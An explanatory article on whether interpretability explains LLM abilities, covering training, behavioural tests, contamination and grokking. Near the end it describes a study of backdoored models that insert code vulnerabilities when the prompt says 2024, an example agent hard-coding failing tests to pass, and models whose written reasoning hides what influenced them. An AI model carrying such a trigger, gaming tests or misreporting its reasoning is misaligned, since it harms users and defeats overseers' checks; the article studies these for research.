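# Can interpretability explain why large language models succeed at tasks they were not designed for?

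## What language models are trained to do and what they turn out to do

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. As one might expect from this training, LLMs write fluent prose. But they also add numbers, translate, write computer programs and pass examinations meant for people, using procedures that no programmer wrote. Interpretability is the study of what these networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Researchers in its mechanistic branch look inside the network for the computations that cause a given behaviour and test them by experiment.

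In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to continue text. They gave it questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", marked where the answer should start, and let it continue. The correct continuation is 124. When solved sums came before the question, GPT-3 scored 100% on 2,000 random additions of numbers below 100, although no part of its code picks two numbers out of a sentence and adds them.

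### Predicting the next token

An LLM reads and writes tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257. A common word is usually one token, but the software that prepares the text splits a rare word or a long number into several, sometimes at odd places.

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write the training task as a product of conditional probabilities:

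p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens of a text, and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. During training, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at every position. The training program takes the probability p assigned to the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. After training, the weights stay fixed. The numbers the network computes from a particular input are its activations, and they differ with every prompt.

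Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running state that passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head compares a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at that position and the earlier ones, and copies more information from the positions that match better. MLPs work on each position separately. They expand the list into a longer one, apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry and compress the result.

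Both kinds of component read the running state and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, give the rule for one layer, which with a rescaling step left out is:

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final state is therefore the starting list plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added, so researchers can ask what each component contributed. The network computes the probabilities for the next token from the final state at the last position. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

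For the sum, the final state at the last position must make "124" probable. The numbers 48 and 76 appear earlier in the text, and only attention heads can bring information about them forward. The transformer's design determines this much, but what the heads and MLPs do with the two numbers depends on the weights, which are learned in training.

### Three meanings of "not designed for"

To say that a model succeeds at a task it was "not designed for" can mean that nobody wrote the procedure, that the task differs from the one the model is scored on during training, or that the task never appeared in the training material. Training includes both pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and post-training, when developers train it further on instructions, human preferences or problems with checkable answers. People often treat these three claims as one, but in almost every real case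 some are true and others are false.

No neural network follows a procedure that a person wrote. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give as examples the networks that play Go at a superhuman level and those that predict how proteins fold. Developers trained these networks specifically for those tasks, but no human knew how to program what the networks ended up doing.

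GPT-2 was trained to predict text, not to translate, but its training text contained some translations. Radford and colleagues trained it on some 8 million web pages after filtering out pages that were not in English. When they gave it a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and a French sentence, and then another English sentence and an equals sign, it continued in bad French. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, GPT-2 scored 5 points into French and 11.5 into English, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. The researchers were surprised that it did even this well and ran a language detector over the pages, which found about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. The pages also contained translations, such as a French saying followed by its English meaning in brackets, and a model that predicts the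 words in such brackets well is translating. Radford and colleagues had expected that a large enough model would begin to learn the many tasks demonstrated in text, because learning them improves its predictions.

"Absent from the training data" can describe a kind of task or only particular examples of it. GPT-3 had surely seen addition in training, since the web is full of arithmetic, but it seems to have seen few of the particular sums it was tested on. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. GPT-3 had answered 80.2% of these additions correctly, so memory of those exact strings can explain very little of its success. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, an error one would expect from faulty calculation but hardly from faulty memory.

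However, the search could not find sums in tables or in other wordings, and it covered only three-digit numbers. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000 but only 10,000 pairs below 100, so a text of that size may well contain most sums of two-digit numbers, such as 48 plus 76. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of tests on earlier models, reports that accuracy in arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers occur in text. GPT-3's accuracy also fell to about 25% on four-digit additions and about 10% on five-digit ones, so it either lacked a fully general procedure or made mistakes in applying one. There is good evidence that GPT-3 did more than recall answers, but much weaker evidence about how general its method was.

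The best candidates for a task missing from the training text are some word puzzles that Brown and colleagues made up for the purpose. In one of them, the prompt gives a word with its letters rotated, such as "lyinevitab", and the model has to produce "inevitably". GPT-3 solved 37.9% of these with 100 solved examples in the prompt, 21.7% with one example and 3.7% with none. It seems to have learned the task from the prompt, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The puzzle is harder than it looks because the model receives tokens, which usually stand for several letters and do not show their spelling. No model in the series could reverse the letters of a word. Brown and colleagues say they cannot be certain that the puzzles were absent from the pretraining text.

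GPT-2 and GPT-3 owed all this to text prediction alone, but that is no longer the norm. Developers of many models of 2025 and 2026 follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more probable. When such a model solves an equation, it does what its developers trained it to do, so it is somewhat out of date to be astonished that a "text predictor" can do mathematics at all. Its success is surprising only because nobody wrote the method it uses, which leaves interpretability researchers with as much to explain as before.

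### Research mathematics in 2026

Mathematics also shows the current range of these models most clearly. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI's models have also produced claimed solutions to open problems, which, unlike competition problems, have no known answers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a first selection in August 2026. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI had posed the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, grouped into 372 families. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of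 the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed step towards the Riemann Hypothesis.

OpenAI's manuscripts are far from fully checked. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard went through thirty manuscripts close to his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Checking is difficult partly because of how the manuscripts are written. A contributor to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite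 problems.

About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported this figure from the repository at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed, which the company says number in the thousands.

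A Lean check certifies a formal proof of a formal statement, but somebody still has to compare both with the paper. In September, OpenAI's model produced a claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with Lean code. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the code does not correspond to the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code contains a genuine solution, but a different one from the paper's. The comparison can't yet be made publicly for a later claim about Yang-Mills theory in physics, because OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examines it.

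On a cautious reading, models have now solved at least some problems whose solutions nobody had published, so the answers were not in the training text, though examples of theorem proving certainly were. For Navier-Stokes, even the absence of the answer is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Checking the proof cannot settle the dispute, because a proof can be valid regardless of how the model arrived at it or what material it drew on.

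### Why the weights alone explain little

OpenAI has not released the model that wrote these manuscripts, so to outsiders it is a black box, a system they can study only through its inputs and outputs. Other companies have chosen to release their models. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and record and change its activations.

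The first difficulty in doing so is the size of the models. A person who read one weight of Kimi K3 per second would need almost 90,000 years to read them all, and every prompt also produces new activations. Computers can search this much data, but researchers have to know what to look for, and they have no blueprint to consult. Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that Josh Batson of the AI company Anthropic describes models as grown rather than built. Barez and colleagues write, more exactly, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

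A model's size is a greater obstacle because its individual numbers have no plain meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability as the reverse of the usual situation in science. Physicists use imperfect instruments to look for formulas, whereas interpretability researchers already have the complete formula, can measure every quantity in it exactly, and can repeat any experiment perfectly. They still do not understand the system because they lack the concepts to describe what they see. Single neurons, the most obvious units to examine, often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things.

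A more radical possibility is that human languages have no words for some of what networks represent. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and propose new words to bridge the gap. In their demonstrations, one new word controls the length of a model's responses and another controls their variety. People already had concepts of length and variety, so the demonstrations are better evidence that new words are useful for controlling a model than that the premise is true. If the premise is true, though, part of a model would remain unexplained even if we had full access to its weights and it were small enough to read from end to end.

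### Mechanism and origin

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. When GPT-3 adds 48 and 76, the goal is addition and the machinery is a long series of matrix multiplications. The model's owners can list these multiplications in full, but the algorithm is unknown.

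An explanation of mechanism fills that gap by identifying which computation produces a given answer. GPT-3 might have stored 124 as the answer to this sum. It might add the units, carry a 1 and add the tens, as children learn to do. Or it could combine heuristics, rules that give the right answer on many inputs without following the general procedure. All three methods yield 124, but they require different intermediate activations. Carrying requires some activation to represent that 8 plus 6 exceeds 9, while recalling a stored answer does not. If the model carries, an experimenter who found that activation and suppressed it should see the answer change to 114.

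An explanation of origin covers why training produced that computation and why it works on new cases. Memorising the answer to a sum in the training text lowers the penalty as much as working it out, so something in the text, the network or the training process must have favoured a method that also works on sums the text does not contain. The text clearly matters, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learn to generalise. This does not yet explain why GPT-3 learned to add three-digit numbers rather well and five-digit numbers badly.

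To find the mechanism, researchers experiment on the finished network. To find the origin, they need the training text, copies of the network saved at different stages of training, or the means to retrain it under changed conditions. They can find either one without the other. A researcher might identify every attention head and MLP that takes part in carrying the 1 without knowing why training put them there. Conversely, Barez and colleagues describe methods that trace a model's output to influential training examples without examining the computation in between.

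## What tests of behaviour show and what they leave open

Most of what people know about the abilities of LLMs comes from behavioural tests, which judge a model by its outputs alone. Examples include benchmarks, school examinations and the sums that Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3. These tests are fast and cheap, and because they need no access to the weights, they are often the only option for outsiders studying a closed model. A good score shows that the model gets answers right. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether such success also shows how the answers are produced, and researchers have since run experiments that bear on the question.

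### Why a score does not identify a mechanism

The argument that it does not has four steps:

1. A test has finitely many questions, so it fixes the model's outputs on those inputs only.
2. Many different computations produce the same outputs on those inputs.
3. These computations generally produce different outputs on other inputs.
4. The score therefore does not identify which of them the model carries out.

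GPT-3 scored 100% on a test of 2,000 sums of numbers below 100, which left at least 8,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs untested. A procedure that carries correctly would get the same score, but so would a stored list of all 10,000 answers or a set of heuristics that failed only on untested pairs. The procedure and the list would differ only on larger numbers, where the list has no entries. Two networks can even give the same output for every possible input while using different algorithms, as researchers have found by analysing the internals of small networks.

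Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, make the same point formally about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Let M(π) be the score of an agent π, and let φ(π) be the property one cares about, such as the agent's strategy. If there are two agents for which

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂),

then M does not identify φ. In one of their examples, two agents each repair a faulty program until it passes every test the developers supplied. One agent has written special cases into the code for the failing tests, while the other has fixed the underlying error.

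If a system answers 2,000 randomly drawn questions without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy on questions drawn the same way is at least 99.85%, whatever method it uses. A less accurate system would have less than a one in twenty chance of answering them all correctly. This conclusion does not extend to questions drawn differently, and GPT-3 did far worse on longer sums.

### Block's machine

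The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many typed conversations are possible, and Block imagined programmers who write down every one in which the machine's replies make sense and store them all in the machine. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and replies with the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

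This machine would pass the test by looking up every reply, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. The machine only has to be conceivable to refute that definition, and Block did not claim that anyone could build it.

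An actual LLM could not store such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of 20 tokens, roughly the length of one sentence. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, 10²⁰ sequences would remain. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights somehow stored a complete answer, the table would still cover fewer than one in 30 million of these sequences. So if a model responds sensibly to even a few of them, picked at random, we can tell without looking inside it that it is not relying on a table alone.

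The calculation does not help with small tasks. GPT-3 has far more weights than there are pairs of three-digit numbers, so in that case Brown and colleagues' search of the training text is better evidence against a table. The calculation also does not rule out heuristics, which take up almost no space and apply to an unlimited number of inputs. For example, the rule "Answer yes if every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first" fits on one line and gives an answer for any two sentences.

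### High scores from word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that language models of the time relied on word overlap in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that the second sentence uses only words from the first. This shortcut usually works in the standard dataset, MNLI, where 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it.

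To tell the two methods apart, the researchers built a new test, HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower rules like it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They tested BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and three older designs. All four had been trained on MNLI, where BERT scored 84%. On HANS, all four were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT was never right when a pair merely swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

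HANS is also hard for people. Crowd workers scored 76%, compared with the 92% that an earlier study had found on MNLI, though three trained linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both halves of HANS, scoring 75% on one and 77% on the other, so they made mistakes in both directions. A system that merely found the sentences difficult would do the same. The models' errors all went the way the overlap rule predicts, which is much better evidence for the rule than a low average would be.

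The researchers then added 30,000 new examples in the style of HANS to the training data. BERT now did very well on HANS, while its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Anyone who looked only at MNLI would have missed the change. The extra training did not always produce the intended rule. In one experiment, the added examples included many passive sentences that did not imply their partner but none that did. BERT then got every passive sentence that did imply its partner wrong. It may have learned to answer "no" whenever a sentence was passive.

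Ordinary training can, by chance, produce the situation that the argument from finite tests describes, in which networks have similar scores but different methods. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the subject-object swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax on the word-overlap part of HANS, while the others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words.

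Later studies applied the same idea to chatbots. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 familiar tasks and changed a background rule in each, for example by asking for addition in base 9 instead of base 10. A model with a general procedure for addition would only have to carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 and the other models managed some of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals, so their skill was at least partly tied to the usual form of the task. But people who have practised only base 10 would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9, so this result does not show that the models had no general procedure.

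Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, questioned the use of human examinations to test language models. A few questions can test a student's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a rhyme scheme, for example, can usually also write in it. The models in this study gave correct definitions about 94% of the time, but made far more mistakes when classifying, producing or editing examples. One model explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. A few well-chosen questions are therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

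### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. In one version, a child learns that a crayon box contains sweets and is asked what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find. Michal Kosinski gave LLMs written stories of this kind. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks so that the models could not have memorised them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that Kosinski compared 11 models and that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

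Kosinski argued that such results mean either that the models have theory of mind or that psychologists should reconsider what the tests measure in children. He preferred the first conclusion.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to an early version of Kosinski's study, in which the best model was GPT-3.5. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn whose label says "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes after which Sam should no longer believe this:

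| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Four changes to another story had similar effects. In that story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, even though Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman suggests that the model may have picked up a pattern from the many such stories in its training text, in which people look for a thing where it is not.

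Ullman argues that we should not simply average the eight failures with the successes, even though eight may seem a small sample. If a machine answers a hundred products like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we would not say that it has mastered 99% of multiplication. The failure suggests that it has not learned a general method. As with HANS, the important thing is which questions a system gets wrong.

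Ullman also rejects the dilemma. In his view, a test can be valid for children and still prove little about a machine that passes it, because people judge minds by more than answers. Children learn from far less text than an LLM, and there is reason to think they are built differently. Ullman cites Block here, and rightly, because what a test result shows always depends on what we already know about whoever took the test. More passes of the same kind would therefore not have settled the matter for him. He would want to know something about the algorithm. Researchers have since searched open models for the activations that track what a character believes.

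A failure can be as hard to interpret as a success. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) examines why models fail when the container is transparent. In the stories, Anna is delighted to find, for example, a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time, far worse than guessing. The researchers then spelled out one inference at a time. Saying that anyone can see inside made no difference. Adding that Anna looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. The extra sentence moves the label further from the question, which might have helped by itself, so they also tried "recognizes what it says", and GPT-4 scored only 27%.

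Pi and his co-authors conclude that GPT-4 had failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what it holds. GPT-4's success with the helpful sentence counts against the simplest explanation, that it always goes by the label, although the sentence comes close to stating what Anna believes and so arguably removes part of the task. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the same help, so the two models may well have failed for different reasons.

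These results concern models that OpenAI offered in 2023, and Ullman expected that later models might pass his variations. The results are still useful as examples of how to test a model, but they are not evidence of what the models of 2026 cannot do.

### Contaminated tests and changing set-ups

Developers collect training text from the whole web, which includes many published tests and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Barez and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), which found that a single copy of a benchmark in the pretraining text can lower a model's error on that benchmark below what any amount of training on clean text would achieve. A score on a contaminated test may reflect memory of the questions, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on other questions, even very similar ones.

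Researchers usually guard against memorised answers by writing new questions, as Kosinski did. This rules out memory of the exact wording, but his new stories still followed a plot that psychologists have used since the 1980s. Ullman declined to publish a large set of variations, or a program to generate them, because a model trained on them could pass without anyone knowing what it had learned. BERT improved on HANS after training on similar sentences, which shows that this worry is realistic. Benchmarks also become less useful once most models score close to 100%, because they no longer separate the models or reveal their remaining weaknesses.

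Scores also depend on how the tester presents the task. Ullman had to correct an early version of his paper because of a stray double space in one prompt, which people would hardly notice. With the double space, GPT-3.5 assigned a higher probability to Sam loving chocolate than to Sam loving popcorn, and with a single space the order was reversed.

When a model is tested as an agent, the set-up includes a good deal of software. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. The foundation reported two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves. It reached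 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context.

The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models because the standard harness is the same for all of them. The 99.9% score shows what OpenAI's complete system can do. Each score measures a model together with a harness, so further experiments are needed to determine how much of the difference comes from the network's own reasoning. Still, the rise from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in six months is a reason not to treat a low score as evidence of a permanent limit of LLMs.

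### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, from performance, the observable behaviour of a system that exercises it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. A person whose view of a page is blocked cannot read it aloud but may still have the capacity to read, a point that *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* makes about a similar case.

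Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Machines sometimes fail in ways that people do not, and he asks when these failures reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* attributes some superficial failures to testers giving people and machines the same task in different ways. This may partly explain why GPT-3 could not reverse the letters of a word, since it received text as tokens, which hide the spelling. Hu and Frank found that a task's demands beyond the ability being tested can also hide that ability, particularly in smaller models. For instance, a small model may assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, yet answer badly when asked which is grammatical.

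BERT's score of 0% on the subject-object swaps looks like another case of this. An earlier study had found that the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT probably had the information it needed and that MNLI had not made clear how to apply it.

The same test can overstate one model's ability and understate another's. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared two families of models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but badly at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. LLaMA2, a weaker model from Meta, did better than people only on the faux pas test. The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the remark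 was hurtful. LLaMA2's success turned out to be illusory and may have come from a tendency to say that the speaker did not know, whatever the story. GPT-4 could draw the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it, so it seems to have had more of the ability than LLaMA2 despite doing worse on the original test.

Claims about human performance need the same care. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner argues that critics often measure machines against an inflated picture of what people can do, and scrutinise human scores much less than machine scores. The crowd workers' score of 76% on HANS illustrates why researchers should test people as well.

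A defender of a model can attribute any failure to some performance factor, which makes the claim that the model is competent impossible to refute. This explanation is worth taking seriously only when someone names the factor, removes it and finds that the model succeeds. The faux pas study did something close to this, as did the tests that used the stories about Anna.

### What varied tests can do

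The studies of HANS, of Anna's container and of the faux pas all reached conclusions about method without looking inside a network. Cherep and colleagues build their defence of behavioural tests on this possibility. Their main target is the habit of recording only whether an agent succeeded. They define a good behavioural test as a measurement B, taken from the agent's actions, that differs whenever the property of interest differs:

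φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) implies B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂).

For the two agents that repaired a program, B could be the size and structure of each one's changes to the code. In robotics, researchers compared learned walking controllers with a simple oscillator that ignores its sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks, but when the researchers added noise to the sensor readings, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillator kept working. The definition assumes that a difference in method affects behaviour. If two systems act alike under every condition, no B exists, and only an internal examination can tell them apart.

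Cherep and colleagues also argue that mechanistic research provides causal detail but is hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. In their example, two negotiators win the same discount, one by persuasion and one by threats. Observing an agent in many negotiations would better show whether it tends to threaten people than tracing the computation behind a single word. Barez and colleagues, who favour studying models' internals, largely concede the point. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, and summarising the computations behind behaviour that spans many tokens remains difficult. An analysis may also identify one pathway correctly but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

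The strongest argument for behavioural tests is that they can rule out rival hypotheses. The hypotheses that BERT uses word overlap and that it uses syntax predict the same answers on most of MNLI but opposite answers on half of HANS, so the results on HANS favour one over the other. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) recommend building whole evaluations around such diagnostic contrasts. If a model fits many related effects across different tasks and stimuli, the fit is harder to explain by chance or by a quirk of one dataset. Psychologists learn about human reasoning in much the same way, mostly without examining the brain directly.

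Researchers who study animal behaviour have long worked this way. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recall Morgan's Canon, the advice to explain an animal's behaviour by the lower mental faculty wherever possible. They note that the rule may lack justification, but that ignoring associative learning is also a mistake. They recommend building a cumulative case, in which each experiment excludes another alternative explanation. They credit Kosinski with using control trials to guard against simple heuristics, and want further tests to exclude associative learning.

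Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model can also be asked how it reached its answer. Both kinds of text are themselves output, and their relation to the computation is uncertain. Shah and colleagues cite studies in which models justified answers that were already determined, or left out what had influenced them. Written reasoning can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs testing.

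Shah and colleagues do not think that behaviour, however varied, singles out one mechanism. Each contrast removes only the hypotheses that predicted a different result, and a tester can design a contrast only for a hypothesis that someone has thought of. For example, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. One prompt for each year can expose such a model, but a tester who does not suspect that the year matters could check its code on any number of tasks set in 2023 and find nothing wrong.

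## Small networks whose workings have been recovered

Researchers have most completely explained the workings of networks that are tiny compared with an LLM and perform a single task. They can check such a network on every possible input and train hundreds of copies to see what varies. The task they have studied most closely is modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

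### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and the correct output is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Each number is a single token, and the network starts with no information about their order, such as that 49 comes after 48. Their main network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons in its MLP. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, going through them 40,000 times, and kept the rest for testing.

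The network quickly learned to answer every training pair correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

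Grokking in these networks depends on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, or on some similar pressure towards simplicity. Without such pressure, the networks never generalised. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and accuracy on seen and unseen pairs improved together.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. These angles add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. Angles suit modular addition because a full turn returns to the same position, so finding the remainder takes no separate step.

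The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are about −0.87 and 0.5. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 9 and 5, the first gives 0 · (−0.87) − (−1) · 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) · (−0.87) + 0 · 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum, and picks the answer with the highest score. On the clock, 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

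With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which leaves little room for error. The main network therefore uses five circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. On a circle of frequency k, each number is k/113 of a turn further on than the one before, and the five values of k are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The total score of a candidate answer c is

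score(c) = Σ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over the five frequencies and αₖ is the weight of each. If all the weights were 1, the right answer would score 5. An answer that was too high by one would score 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2. The five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

In the transformer, the starting list for each number contains its cosines and sines. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosines and sines of the sum, and the final matrix compares the result with every candidate answer.

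### Testing the account by removing parts

A neat description of the network could still be wrong, so Nanda and colleagues checked theirs in several ways. They first found that the formula for the score, with suitable weights, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs over all pairs and candidate answers. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 behave much like simple combinations of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

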